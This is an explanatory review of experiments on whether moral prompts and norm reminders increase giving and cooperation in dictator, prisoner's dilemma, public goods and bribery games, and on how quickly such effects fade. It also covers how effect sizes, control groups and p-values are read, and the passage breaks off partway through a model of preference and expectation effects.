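# Do Moral Prompts Raise Giving in Economic Games, and How Long Does the Effect Last?

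## The games, the prompts and how an effect is measured

A moral prompt is a question or message that draws people's attention to what is morally right just before they make a choice. Economists and psychologists test these prompts in economic games, which are short paid exercises where each decision moves real money between people. They want to know whether a prompt makes people give more, and whether the extra giving lasts once the prompt is gone.

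In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2019), Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues gave each participant 20 cents and paired them with a stranger who had nothing. Before some participants decided how much to give, the researchers asked them "what do you personally think is the morally right thing to do" in the situation. Others were asked what their society considers right, and a control group went straight to the decision. The control group gave away 21.2% of the money on average, while participants who had answered either question gave 30.6%.

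### Three games

The 20-cent task is a dictator game. One player, the dictator, divides a sum of money (the endowment) with a stranger who must accept the division. In this version, dictators could give any even number of cents from 0 to 20. A purely selfish dictator keeps all 20, since the stranger cannot retaliate.

Most people give something even without a moral prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes a 1994 experiment with $10 in which 79% of dictators gave some of it away and 21% gave exactly half. It also reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Average giving was 28.35% of the endowment in the 2011 analysis and 29.65% in the 2022 one. The control group with the 20 cents gave a slightly smaller share than these averages.

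How much people give depends heavily on the options they have, though. In a 2007 study by the economist John List, which the encyclopedia also covers, both players started with $5 and dictators received another $5 to share. In this version, 71% of dictators gave something. A different group could either share the extra $5 or take up to $5 from the other player. Only 10% of that group gave anything, and on average the group took $2.48. So the amount someone gives in a dictator game is not a reliable measure of their general generosity. If adding an option can change giving this much, a moral question could plausibly have some effect too, and an effect found in one version of the game could plausibly be missing from another.

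In a prisoner's dilemma, both players make a choice. Capraro and colleagues gave each player 10 cents to keep (defect) or pass to the other player (cooperate), and doubled any money passed on. If the other player cooperates, you receive 20 cents, so you end with 30 if you keep your own 10 and 20 if you pass it on. If the other player defects, you end with 10 if you keep your money and nothing if you pass it on. Defecting leaves you 10 cents better off in both cases, so a selfish player always defects. But two selfish players end with 10 cents each, while two cooperators would end with 20.

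Here too, many people don't make the selfish choice. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites an experiment in which 37% of participants cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, 47% cooperated with stakes one-tenth the size. The difference was not statistically significant.

A public goods game has the same conflict but allows partial cooperation. Players choose how much to put into a shared account, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. *Do the Right Thing* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2014) used a two-player version. Each player got 10 points per round, at 12 points to the dollar, and could put in any part of them, to the hundredth of a point. The experimenters multiplied the account by 1.4 and split it evenly, so each point put in returned 0.7 to each player. The giver lost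 0.3 on every point while the pair gained 0.4, so a selfish player would put in nothing.

The payoffs of the two games line up as follows, if players of the public goods game give either everything or nothing.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma (cents) | Public goods game (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 20 each | 14 each |
| You give, the other keeps | you 0, the other 30 | you 7, the other 17 |
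| You keep, the other gives | you 30, the other 0 | you 17, the other 7 |
| Both keep | 10 each | 10 each |

Only one player makes a choice in the dictator game, unlike in the other two. This matters for prompts because a dictator has no reason to think about what the other person will do, while a player in the other games may be willing to give only if the partner seems likely to give too. Capraro and colleagues mention earlier work that fits this difference, in which people who give in the dictator game typically cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but many who cooperate there give nothing as dictators.

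### One decision or twenty

The dictators in the online 20-cent game made one decision each, a format economists call a one-shot game. Dal Bó and Dal Bó had students play their public goods game for twenty rounds, and after each round a computer randomly rematched every player with someone from the same group of eight.

Repeating a game doesn't change how a selfish player behaves as long as everyone knows when it ends. *Action Being Character* makes this argument for the prisoner's dilemma by reasoning backward from the last round, where everyone defects because there is no future goodwill to protect. Knowing that, players have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Real players cooperate much more than this at first, then drift towards defection. In public goods games, contributions usually start out substantial and shrink round by round.

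Much of what happens in between depends on the other players. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, varied how often participants' partners cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants' own cooperation closely followed their partners' rate when partners did not enforce cooperation through punishment. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* switched to single decisions without feedback because shared history influenced choices so strongly that it was hard to see the effect under study clearly.

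This makes it hard to say how long a prompt's effect lasts. A moral message might move a player from giving 2 points to giving 5. The partner sees the 5 and gives more in the next round to somebody else in the group, who then does the same. Three rounds later the first player may still be giving 5 because the others have been generous, and may have forgotten the message. Conversely, a player who still thinks that giving is right may stop after meeting two partners who gave nothing. The level of giving in later rounds is therefore weak evidence of whether the prompt itself is still having an effect. A second dictator game is a cleaner test, because the recipient does nothing that the dictator could react to.

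### Three kinds of norm

Prompts differ in the standard they bring to mind. A personal norm is what an individual thinks is the right thing to do, whatever others think. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, give the example of someone who disapproves of redistributing wealth but lives in a society that favours it. Her personal norm about paying tax may be laxer than her society's.

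An injunctive social norm is what people believe others approve of or think one should do. *Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014) describes an experiment in which people who saw someone drop litter were less likely to drop their own if the rubbish already on the ground had been swept into a pile. They could tell that many people littered there, but also that somebody disapproved.

A descriptive social norm is what people believe others actually do. In another example from Raihani and McAuliffe, hotel guests reuse their towels more often after learning that earlier guests in the same room reused theirs. Descriptive norms can work against injunctive ones. Visitors to an American forest stole more petrified wood when signs said that many past visitors had taken some, even though other signs prohibited it.

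In a dictator game, Raihani and McAuliffe showed some dictators a descriptive prompt, "Most Player 1s give $0.20 or more to Player 2", and others an injunctive one, "It is suggested that Player 1 give $0.20 or more".

Papers do not always use these labels in the same way. Capraro and colleagues labelled their question about what society considers morally right "descriptive", but by the definitions above it concerns an injunctive norm.

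Bašić and Verrina had participants rate every possible action in four games on a six-point scale of appropriateness, once by their own opinion and once by society's. They paid participants 30 euro cents for each rating of society's opinion that matched the most common answer. They paid nothing for ratings of one's own opinion, since these have no correct answer. The two sets of ratings were correlated, but in all four games they differed substantially for individual people. People can therefore answer differently when asked about their own view than when asked about society's.

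### Reading the numbers

Comparing people who saw a prompt with people who didn't is useful only if the two groups were similar beforehand. Experimenters therefore choose at random who sees the prompt, so generous people are about equally likely to land in either group. Capraro and colleagues also excluded participants who misunderstood the game, and they tested understanding before asking the moral question. Otherwise the question might have influenced who was excluded.

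Experiments need a control group because behaviour can change without a moral prompt. Dal Bó and Dal Bó interrupted play after round ten to show a message. In groups that saw a blank message, contributions still rose by about half a point, out of ten, in the next round. Economists call this a restart effect. Comparing only the rounds before and after a moral message would wrongly attribute that half point to the message.

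The same effect can sound larger as a relative increase than in percentage points or cents. In the 20-cent experiment, giving rose from 21.2% to 30.6% of the endowment. This is a rise of 9.4 percentage points, or about two cents. It is also a 44% increase, because 9.4 is 44% of 21.2.

To compare experiments with different stakes and scales, researchers use an effect size, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. The two common versions are Cohen's d and Hedges' g, which are almost the same in large samples, but Hedges' g includes a correction for small ones. *Taking games*, a meta-analysis of 39 experiments, found that dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money when the task was to take from the recipient and 27.5% when the task was to give. This gap of 8 percentage points came to d = 0.26, which implies a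 standard deviation of roughly 30 points. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so a gap most people would call noticeable counts as small here because individual dictators differ so much.

A gap between the groups could still be due to luck, since a few unusually generous people may land in the prompted group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the prompt had no effect. To compute theirs, Dal Bó and Dal Bó kept the contributions fixed and had a computer randomly reassign the messages 10,000 times. They calculated the share of reassignments that produced a result as extreme as the real one, then doubled it to allow for effects in either direction. Capraro and colleagues used a regression and got p = 0.005 for the 20-cent experiment, which means that if their questions made no difference, a gap at least that large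 would turn up about once in 200 such experiments.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. With thousands of participants, even a trivial gap becomes significant, so a small p-value does not mean a large effect. An experiment may also be too small to detect a real effect, so a large p-value does not prove that there is none.

### Prompts, primes and guessing what the experimenter wants

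Moral prompts are easy to confuse with priming, which psychologists study as a separate topic. *Smelly primes* defines priming as the influence of incidental stimuli on what people think and do, without their being aware of it. In a typical experiment, participants unscramble sentences that contain words about politeness, in what looks like a language test, and the experimenter then watches whether they behave more politely. Some researchers have combined priming with economic games. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2007 experiment in which participants saw words such as "spirit", "divine" and "sacred" before playing a dictator game.

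Dai and colleagues pooled 351 priming studies and found an average effect of d = 0.37, which they take as evidence that priming is real. *Priming* (2026), a Replication Index blog post about their analysis, disputes this, mainly because selective reporting of small studies can produce an impressive average. The post challenges the claim that cues steer people who are unaware of the influence, not the claim that people respond to cues they notice.

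A 2003 study of the prisoner's dilemma reported that unscrambling sentences with cooperative or competitive words changed how willing people were to cooperate. It had 56 participants in four conditions, about 14 in each. Belaus, Reyna and Freidin (2018), in *Testing the effect of cooperative/competitive priming on the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, repeated it with 346 students and preregistered the study, meaning that they published the design and analysis plan before collecting the data. The two kinds of words made no significant difference to the students' intention to cooperate (p = 0.40). Belaus and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the materials because the originals were lost, so this is not quite the same experiment, but its larger sample makes it a much better guide than the 2003 study.

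Most of the evidence on moral prompts concerns explicit questions and messages, which participants read and often have to answer, so the dispute over unconscious influence mostly doesn't apply to them. But someone who has just answered a question about what is morally right can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see next, and may give more to oblige. A change in behaviour that comes from guessing what the experimenter wants is called a demand effect.

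Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because only the prompted group gets a hint about what the experimenter wants. One remedy is to give the control group a hint as well. Dal Bó and Dal Bó showed some groups a plain suggestion to contribute all 10 points and showed others the same suggestion with a moral principle. Participants who only wanted to please the experimenter got about the same hint in both cases, so any extra giving under the moral message needs another explanation.

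## Asking dictators about norms before they choose

One of the simplest prompts is a single sentence, "Note that he relies on you". In *Promoting helping behavior with framing in dictator games* (2006), the economist Pablo Brañas-Garza added it to the end of some dictators' instructions and left it out of others'. He tested this in a classroom and in a regular experiment. Dictators who read the sentence gave more. Low offers became much rarer, according to *Note that he relies on you* (2007), a blog post about the study.

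An earlier experiment, Brañas-Garza and Morales's (2005) *Moral Framing in Dictator Games by Short Sentences*, used the same idea with extra-credit points instead of money. It compared two baseline groups with two groups that read an added sentence stressing either the recipient's powerlessness or the idea of returning kindness. Purely selfish choices disappeared in the groups that read an added sentence.

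Dictators tend to give little when they know nothing about the recipient, and more when they learn something about that person. But "he relies on you" gives dictators almost no new information, since they already know that the recipient has no say. The sentence probably works by changing what they think about. In *Mine or ours*, Bergh and Wichardt (2022) interpret it as making the moral side of the task, another person's dependence on the decision, more noticeable.

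Brañas-Garza's result could also be a demand effect, since only the prompted group got a hint that the experimenter cared about the recipient. Bergh and Wichardt found that small differences in instructions, which researchers probably don't intend as prompts, change how much dictators give. So Brañas-Garza's result shows that one sentence can affect giving, but not that its moral content was the reason. A control group with an equally long neutral sentence would have helped.

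### Thinking about other people's choices

Brañas-Garza's sentence is about the recipient. Krupka and Weber (2009), in *The focusing and informational effects of norms on pro-social behavior*, instead turned dictators' attention to what other people do and approve of. Their dictators had only two options, a fair division and a selfish one. Sabato (2025), in *Thinking of norms—or being told what they are*, describes three ways in which they brought in other people:

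- Some dictators thought about what others had done, which is a descriptive norm.
- Some thought about what others believed one should do, which is an injunctive norm.
- Some saw information about what others had actually done.

All three made the fair division more common, by similar amounts. The effect was large, at g = 0.80 for dictators who had to think about norms before choosing (D'Adda, Drouvelis and Nosenzo, 2016, *Norm Elicitation in Within-Subject Designs*). With only two options, the standard deviation of the choice can't be more than about 50 percentage points, so the share of dictators choosing the fair division rose by at most about 40 points. The moral questions in the 20-cent experiment raised giving by 9.4 points, which is an effect size of about 0.3 if those dictators varied about as much as dictators usually do, with a standard deviation of roughly 30 points.

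Krupka and Weber tested two ideas from psychology. The focusing effect is that a norm influences people only when something draws their attention to it. The informational effect is that a norm influences people more strongly the more they see others following it.

Suppose you ask two dictators how many people out of ten would choose the fair division, and one guesses two while the other guesses eight. The informational effect gives the dictator who guessed eight a stronger reason to be fair. The focusing effect gives both a stronger reason than a dictator who never considered the question, because both have now thought about the choice as one between sharing and not sharing. Krupka and Weber found that dictators were more generous when they expected or observed more generosity from others, and that even those who expected or observed little of it were more generous than dictators without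 a prompt.

Thinking about selfish people makes dictators less selfish, although it would do the opposite if people only copied each other. Most dictators probably already believe that a fair split is right, but standard instructions don't remind them of this. Picturing other people keeping the money does, because it requires thinking about what those people could have done instead. Dictators' belief that people should share doesn't depend on how many do.

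The petrified forest, where signs about past thefts led to more theft, may only seem to contradict this. The other signs had probably already reminded visitors of the rule, so the news about other thieves could add only the informational effect, which encouraged theft.

Because Krupka and Weber used a dictator game, nobody was giving in the hope of getting something back. The link between expectations and giving is still hard to interpret, because generous people may expect others to be like them. Showing dictators other people's choices provides better evidence for the informational effect, since a dictator's own generosity doesn't determine what the experimenter shows them.

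### Later tests of the same two norms

Results from later experiments on descriptive norms are less consistent. Raihani and McAuliffe gave online dictators $1. Telling them that most people gave a certain amount did not seem to affect giving, but suggesting that they give that amount made them more likely to give at least that much.

Sabato found a similar difference with donations to charity. Among 392 participants, those who first thought about what one ought to do donated more than those who thought about what most people do, and more than a control group. Sabato had predicted this partly because people tend to believe they are more generous than average, so someone who thinks vaguely about other donors may imagine small donations and feel justified in giving little.

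This doesn't fit easily with Krupka and Weber's finding that low expectations still increased generosity. The type of decision may explain the difference. Sabato points out that an equal split is the common norm in dictator games, but there is no clear rule for how much to give to a charity. Thinking about other dictators may remind people of the equal split even if they expect few to choose it, while thinking about other donors doesn't bring any particular amount to mind.

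Windrich, Kierspel and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games*, compared two other messages in a study of 550 people. Telling some dictators the average amount that previous dictators had given changed their decisions, but telling others what a fully self-interested person should do had no detectable effect. The second result is some evidence that dictators don't simply follow whatever the instructions suggest, since the message about self-interest should then have made them more selfish. It isn't conclusive, because people may be more willing to follow a hint that makes them look good.

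Information about the injunctive norm also did not significantly increase giving in anonymous dictator games, according to research described in the review *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021). The review concludes that dictators mainly follow their personal norms. Capraro and colleagues tested this more directly by asking some dictators for their own view and others for society's. But Krupka and Weber's dictators became more generous after thinking about other people's views, so what others approve of matters in at least some settings. The results may differ because being told a norm has a different effect from working it out yourself.

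### Paying people to identify the norm

When no money is at stake, people asked what is socially appropriate may answer carelessly or describe the norm in a way that flatters their own behaviour. In 2013, Krupka and Weber published a method that gives people a financial reason to answer accurately. Participants read about a situation and a list of possible actions, then rate how socially appropriate each action is. As in Bašić and Verrina's study, they earn money if their ratings match other people's.

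If you think that keeping all the money is fine but expect everyone else to call it very inappropriate, you earn more by answering "very inappropriate". The ratings should therefore reflect what people believe others consider appropriate, which is the injunctive norm, rather than their own opinions.

The payment rewards any match, though, so two participants who both rated every action "very appropriate" would earn as much as two who both reported the norm. The method works only if the norm is the most obvious thing to match on. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) provides some evidence that it usually is. The study collected ratings of dictator giving from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and the norms were stable across these groups.

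In the dictator game, participants rate an equal split as the most appropriate action and keeping 70% or more as inappropriate. These ratings also help explain why John List's dictators gave much less when they could also take money. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review, participants rate giving nothing as far less appropriate in the standard game than in a game where the dictator could have taken something.

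Researchers designed the task to measure norms, but it may also work as a prompt. Rating how appropriate each choice is requires people to think about norms, which should change what they do next if the focusing effect is real.

### Rating bribery before playing a bribery game

D'Adda and colleagues tested this with 204 participants at the University of Birmingham. Half rated the appropriateness of bribery before playing a bribery game, and the other half rated it afterwards.

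The game had three roles. A firm started with 60 units of experimental money, a public official with 30 and a citizen with 80. The firm could offer the official a bribe of 4 to 8 units, and making the offer cost it 2 units even if the official refused. If the official accepted, the payoffs of the firm and the official each rose by three times the bribe, and the citizen's fell by seven times the bribe. With a bribe of 8, the firm ended with 82 units, the official with 54 and the citizen with 24. The citizen could then pay to punish either of them, and each unit spent took 3 units from the player punished.

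Participants rated offering a bribe, accepting it, punishing the firm and punishing the official, each on a four-point scale. They earned £0.50 for each rating that matched that of another randomly chosen person in the session.

Rating first made little difference to the firms. Of those that rated first, 32% offered no bribe, compared with 27% of those that played first (p = 0.595). With only 34 firms in each group, this is a difference of two firms. The average bribe was slightly lower among firms that rated first (4.78 against 5.29 units), but this difference wasn't significant either. Officials accepted bribes at very similar rates in both groups, with about half willing to accept the smallest bribe and about 80% the largest.

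Citizens showed the clearest sign of an effect. Those who played first spent 1.2 to 1.4 units on average to punish the firm, whatever the size of the bribe. Among those who rated first, spending rose with the bribe, from 1.03 units for the smallest to 2.35 for the largest. For the largest bribe, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.062. But D'Adda and colleagues compared many outcomes, so at least one was likely to look notable by chance, and none of the differences in punishment was significant after they corrected for this.

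With 34 firms per group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as Krupka and Weber's 0.80. It had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, roughly the size in the 20-cent experiment. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the rating task on bribery, but only weak evidence against a small one.

The ratings suggest why a reminder might have had little room to change behavior here. Of the participants who had just played as firms, 94% rated offering a bribe as inappropriate, but 73% had offered one, so most of those who offered bribes knew the norm and broke it anyway. A reminder helps only if people had not thought of the norm, which is unlikely because the instructions used the word "bribe".

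### Why the effects differ so much

D'Adda and colleagues compared their results with those of three other experiments that asked about norms before a choice. Krupka and Weber ran the first. Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) used the ultimatum game, which works like a dictator game except that the recipient can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. Barr and colleagues (2015) studied discrimination in a game where participants divide money between other people.

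| Behaviour after the question about norms | Incentivised rating task? | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving by dictators | No | 0.80, significant |
| Offers in the ultimatum game | No | 0.40, not significant |
| Discrimination between other people | Yes | Small, not significant |
| Offering, accepting and punishing bribes | Yes | Mostly small, not significant |

Asking about norms tended to increase giving and punishment of corruption, and to reduce bribery and discrimination, as the focusing effect predicts. But most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

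One of the two reasons D'Adda and colleagues suggest for the gap is that Krupka and Weber, and Bicchieri and Chavez, did not use the incentivised rating task. The task may have a weaker effect because someone trying to match a stranger's answer for £0.50 may think more about the stranger than about their own obligations.

The other reason is that the bribery frame may itself be a moral prompt. If the words "bribe" and "official" already make everybody think about right and wrong, participants who play first have been prompted too, and the experiment compares two prompted groups. A dictator game with neutral instructions leaves more room for a question about norms to have an effect. D'Adda and colleagues cite in support a 2015 experiment by Banerjee, in which describing the same game neutrally or as bribery changed people's behaviour and their judgements of what was appropriate.

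Comparing these experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the experiments differed in both the task and the outcome. In the two with larger effects, researchers asked about norms without the incentivised task and measured how much of their own money people offered someone else, while the two with small effects used the task and measured something else. Putting the incentivised task before an ordinary dictator game would help to separate the explanations.

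The ultimatum result is also harder to interpret than the dictator result because responders, unlike recipients in a dictator game, can reject an offer. A proposer who has just thought about fairness may expect an unfair offer to be rejected, and may offer more to avoid losing everything. *The effect of nudging personal and injunctive norms on the trade-off* (2020) cites the result as evidence that changing the injunctive norm changes offers, but fear of rejection could also explain it.

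D'Adda and colleagues also checked whether playing a game changes people's later answers about norms. In their own data and two other studies, no effect was larger than 0.25, and none was significant. They therefore advise researchers who want both measurements from the same people to ask about norms after the game.

### When the norm changes but the giving doesn't

A prompt can work through norms only if people act on them. Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo (2017) tested this connection in *The importance of peers for compliance with norms of fair sharing*, with 850 participants in Nottingham. They changed the situation so that the norm shifted, then checked whether giving shifted with it. They did not prompt anyone to think about norms before giving.

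In one version of the game, two dictators had £12 each and could each give up to £4 to the same recipient, who had nothing. The second dictator decided how much to give for each amount the first dictator, the peer, might have given. In another version there was no peer, and the recipient received between £0 and £4 by chance. Other participants played equivalent versions in which dictators could take money as well as give it.

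A separate group of 134 participants used the incentivised task to rate the dictators' options from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). On average, they rated giving £2 at 0.14 if the peer had given nothing, but −0.36 if the peer had given £4. The pattern reversed when the money came from chance, with giving £2 rated −0.04 if the recipient had nothing and 0.28 if the recipient already had £4.

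On average, dictators' giving changed by less than a penny for every extra pound the peer gave, although following the norm would have meant giving more after a generous peer. In the version without a peer, dictators gave about 31 pence less for every pound the recipient had received by chance, which is the direction predicted from the ratings.

Gächter and colleagues based their predictions on a simple model of how people trade off money and norms:

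satisfaction = money kept + γ × appropriateness of the action

Here γ (gamma) is how much a person cares about following norms. It varies from person to person and determines how much money someone will give up to do something more appropriate.

The model helps to show why a large change in ratings can have little effect on behaviour. A dictator's choice depends on how much *more* appropriate it is to give an extra pound. By Gächter and colleagues' estimates, an extra pound raised the rating by about 0.36 when the peer had given nothing, so it was worth giving for someone with γ above 1/0.36, or 2.8. When the peer had given £4, an extra pound raised the rating by about 0.44, and the threshold fell to 2.3. Only people with γ between 2.3 and 2.8 would give more as a result. The peer's generosity made all the lower amounts look much worse together, so the gain in rating from giving one more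 pound changed little.

Gächter and colleagues' explanation is that participants disagreed about what the norm was and differed in how willing they were to follow it. Some dictators gave more after a generous peer, some gave less and some didn't respond, so the average hid a good deal of variation. Panchanathan and colleagues found the same mixture in an earlier experiment (2013) with two dictators and one recipient.

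The design may also have hidden some peer influence. A generous peer sets an example but also leaves the recipient with more money, and in the version without a peer, dictators gave less to recipients who already had money. These two effects could cancel out, leaving an average response near zero. This might be why Krupka and Weber found that observing generous people increased generosity while Gächter and colleagues did not. Letting dictators watch a peer give to a different recipient would separate the example from the change in the recipient's wealth.

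## A moral message in the middle of twenty rounds

Dal Bó and Dal Bó ran four experiments on the effect of moral messages with students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students played ten rounds of the two-person public goods game, read a message on their screens, and then kept playing.

The first experiment had 320 students in forty groups of eight. The computer randomly picked one of five messages for each group, and eight groups saw each message. Students played only with partners who saw the same one. They knew from the start that a random message would appear after round ten, so they had no reason to take it as a response to their play. Otherwise, generous students might have taken a moral message as a sign that everyone else was giving too little, and cut back.

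### Five messages

- The golden rule message defined a moral action as one that "treats others the way you would like others to treat you".
- The utilitarian message defined it as one that "maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs".
- The plain suggestion was "You could consider allocating all your endowment to the joint account".
- The self-regarding message described the assumption in game theory that rational people maximise their own payoffs.
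- The last message was blank.

Every message except the blank one ended with the number of points a student would contribute by following it, which was 0 for the self-regarding message and 10 for the other three. Dal Bó and Dal Bó wanted to rule out misunderstanding as the reason if the moral messages failed.

One moral message is based on utilitarianism, which judges an action by its results, and the other on the golden rule, which is to treat others as you would want to be treated. In this game both lead to putting in everything. Each point you put in raises the pair's total by 0.4, and you would want your partner to put in everything too.

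### The jump in round eleven

The table shows average contributions out of 10 points. The figures for single rounds come from a 2009 working paper by Dal Bó and Dal Bó on the same experiments.

| Message | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 12 | Round 15 | Round 20 | Change in average, rounds 1–10 to rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | 1.11 | 4.38 | 3.43 | 1.71 | 1.23 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | 2.47 | 4.97 | 4.17 | 3.69 | 2.45 | +0.37 |
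| Suggestion | 1.77 | 3.70 | 2.44 | 1.74 | 1.39 | −0.84 |
| Self-regarding | 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 1.31 | 1.09 | −1.08 |
| Blank | 1.64 | 2.18 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 1.02 | −0.82 |

Contributions nearly quadrupled in one round after the golden rule message, rising by 3.27 points. They also rose by 0.54 points after the blank message and by 1.93 after the plain suggestion to contribute. So about 0.5 points of the golden rule's rise probably came from the restart effect, and a plain suggestion would have added another 1.4. That leaves about 1.3 points for the moral principle. The same subtraction leaves only about 0.6 points for the utilitarian message.

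Both moral messages and the suggestion raised contributions significantly more than the blank message did (p < 0.001 for the golden rule, 0.027 for the utilitarian message and 0.010 for the suggestion). But only the golden rule raised them significantly more than the suggestion did (p = 0.031, against 0.361 for the utilitarian message). If Dal Bó and Dal Bó had used only a blank message for comparison, they would have attributed to the utilitarian principle an increase that a plain request almost matched.

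The evidence is also limited, even though the study had 320 students. Students in the same group influence each other, so Dal Bó and Dal Bó treated each group's average as a single observation, which gave them eight observations per message.

About half of the golden rule's measured lead over the suggestion comes from a difference that existed before anyone had read a message. In round eleven, golden-rule groups contributed only 0.68 points more than suggestion groups. The other 0.66 points of the lead come from their lower contributions in round ten. Comparing changes is still reasonable, since the golden-rule groups had been giving less in every round since the fifth, so round ten wasn't a one-off dip.

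The suggestion also controls imperfectly for a demand effect. "You could consider" is mild and gives no reason for contributing, while the moral messages do. Some of their advantage may therefore come from giving a reason of any kind. A message that didn't mention morality but pointed out that both players earn more if both contribute would have tested this.

Giving 3.27 more points cost a student only about one point, or 8 cents. Average earnings rose 13% from round ten to round eleven in the golden-rule groups and 9% in the utilitarian groups, because partners were giving more too. Giving increased both among students who had been contributing nothing and among those who had already been contributing, and Dal Bó and Dal Bó found no significant difference between men and women.

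The self-regarding message had almost no effect. Contributions fell by 0.09 points in the next round. The message probably cancelled the small rise that a pause produces. Contributions were already too low to fall much further.

### The fade

By round fifteen, less than a fifth of the rise from the golden rule message remained, and contributions ended close to their round-ten level. The utilitarian message's effect lasted somewhat longer, with about half of the rise left in round fifteen, but those groups were also back where they started by round nineteen. The suggestion lost about two-thirds of its effect in a single round.

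Contributions in this game normally keep falling, so returning to the round-ten level is still a gain over the usual decline. In groups with a blank message, the average contribution was 0.82 points lower in the last ten rounds than in the first ten. The suggestion groups fell by almost exactly the same amount, so over ten rounds the suggestion made no lasting difference. The golden-rule groups held steady and the utilitarian groups rose slightly. Compared with the blank message, the golden-rule message raised contributions by about 0.8 points a round and the utilitarian message by about 1.2.

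Over these longer averages, the utilitarian message raised giving more than both the blank message (p = 0.019) and the suggestion (p = 0.007), although in round eleven it had not clearly done better than the suggestion. Its moral content seems to have mattered more for how long the increase lasted than for its initial size.

The result for the golden rule is borderline. Its lead over the suggestion (0.85 points, p = 0.036) was nearly the same as its lead over the blank message (0.83 points, p = 0.103), but only the first was statistically significant. The p-values differ because the test also depends on how much individual groups varied, so these results don't show that the golden rule worked better than a suggestion but no better than a blank message. The two moral messages did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, and in the last few rounds neither produced significantly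 higher contributions than the other messages.

### Adding punishment

Dal Bó and Dal Bó suspected that students were still willing to give but had become frustrated with partners who gave little. In this game, the only way to protest is to contribute less, which also hurts whoever you meet next. In their second experiment, both players saw what the other had contributed after each round and could then reduce the other's payoff by giving up a quarter of a point for each point removed.

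This experiment had 136 students. Eight groups saw the blank message and nine saw the golden rule, which Dal Bó and Dal Bó chose because its effect had faded fastest.

Students contributed more from the start when they could punish, but contributions still declined over the first ten rounds. After the golden rule message, contributions rose from 3.08 points in round ten to 6.19 in round eleven, and they were still at 5.01 in round twenty, 1.93 points above round ten. The golden-rule groups without punishment kept 0.12 points of their gain. With the blank message, contributions fell by 0.26 points between round ten and round twenty.

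The immediate jump was about as large as in the first experiment (p = 0.87 for the difference), so punishment didn't make students respond more strongly to the message. It did stop their contributions from falling back afterward. The blank-message groups could punish too but stayed at around 2.7 points, so punishment without the moral message was not enough to raise contributions.

One flaw in the comparison is that, by chance, the groups that later saw the golden rule were already punishing more before they read it. In round ten they removed 2.87 points on average, compared with 1.10 in the other groups (p = 0.01). Groups that punish heavily might have sustained any gain better, with or without a moral message. However, heavier punishment had not led to noticeably higher contributions in the first ten rounds.

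High contributions also didn't raise these students' earnings. After the message, golden-rule groups contributed 5.35 points on average and removed 2.77 points from each other per round. If those figures count the points taken from the partner, as the students' total earnings suggest, each student earned roughly 8.7 points a round. That is less than the roughly 9.7 points in groups with the blank message, and less than the 10 points each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Students in this experiment earned $20.71 on average, compared with $23.18 in the first one.

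Ten rounds may be too short to judge punishment by its costs. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, describe a 2008 experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton in which fixed groups played fifty rounds. The gains from punishment clearly outweighed its costs, because the threat of it was often enough to keep people contributing.

Moral messages might also reduce the need for punishment if players send them to each other. In *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013), fixed groups of four played a public goods game for thirty rounds, and each player could contribute up to 20 units per round. In rounds eleven to twenty, some groups could punish, some could send each other a message, and some could do both. The message read "One should contribute", followed by an amount the sender chose and one of three reasons: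 that everyone would be better off, that it was what one should do, or that there would otherwise be consequences.

In rounds sixteen to twenty, groups that could both punish and send messages contributed an average of 14.46 units, compared with 10.65 for groups that could only punish and 9.90 for groups that could only send messages. The message-only groups had started almost as high as the groups with both options, but their contributions then fell. This is close to the Berkeley pattern, in which words alone have a quick effect that then fades. But the Spanish groups with both options punished much less than the punishment-only groups, averaging about 0.16 punishment points per member against 1.24, and earned 31% more over those ten rounds.

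The difference in costs may come from who wrote the message. Players in the Spanish groups could tell someone how much more they wanted, so they no longer needed punishment to communicate it. The Berkeley students read one message from a computer and could communicate afterwards only by taking money away. The Spanish groups also stayed together, so a player who sent a warning could benefit if the recipient changed.

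The effect of criticism alone also seems to wear off. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a forty-round experiment in which contributions kept rising when players could pay to punish each other. When players could only express disapproval publicly, contributions rose for a while and then fell.

### Expecting more from others, or wanting to give more

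A moral message can raise giving in two ways. A student may come to feel that a larger contribution is right, which Dal Bó and Dal Bó call a preference effect. Or a student may expect more from partners who have read the same message, and give more in response, which they call an expectation effect. The 2009 working paper by Dal Bó and Dal Bó has a simple model of how the two combine:

satisfaction = money + r × (own contribution × partner's contribution) − d × (own contribution − ideal contribution)²

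Here r measures how much a player enjoys returning generosity, d measures how much it bothers the player to fall short of their own moral ideal, and the ideal is the contribution they consider right. Each point put into the account costs its owner 0.3 points, so the player's best contribution works out as:

best contribution = ideal − 0.15/d + (r/2d) × what the partner is expected to give

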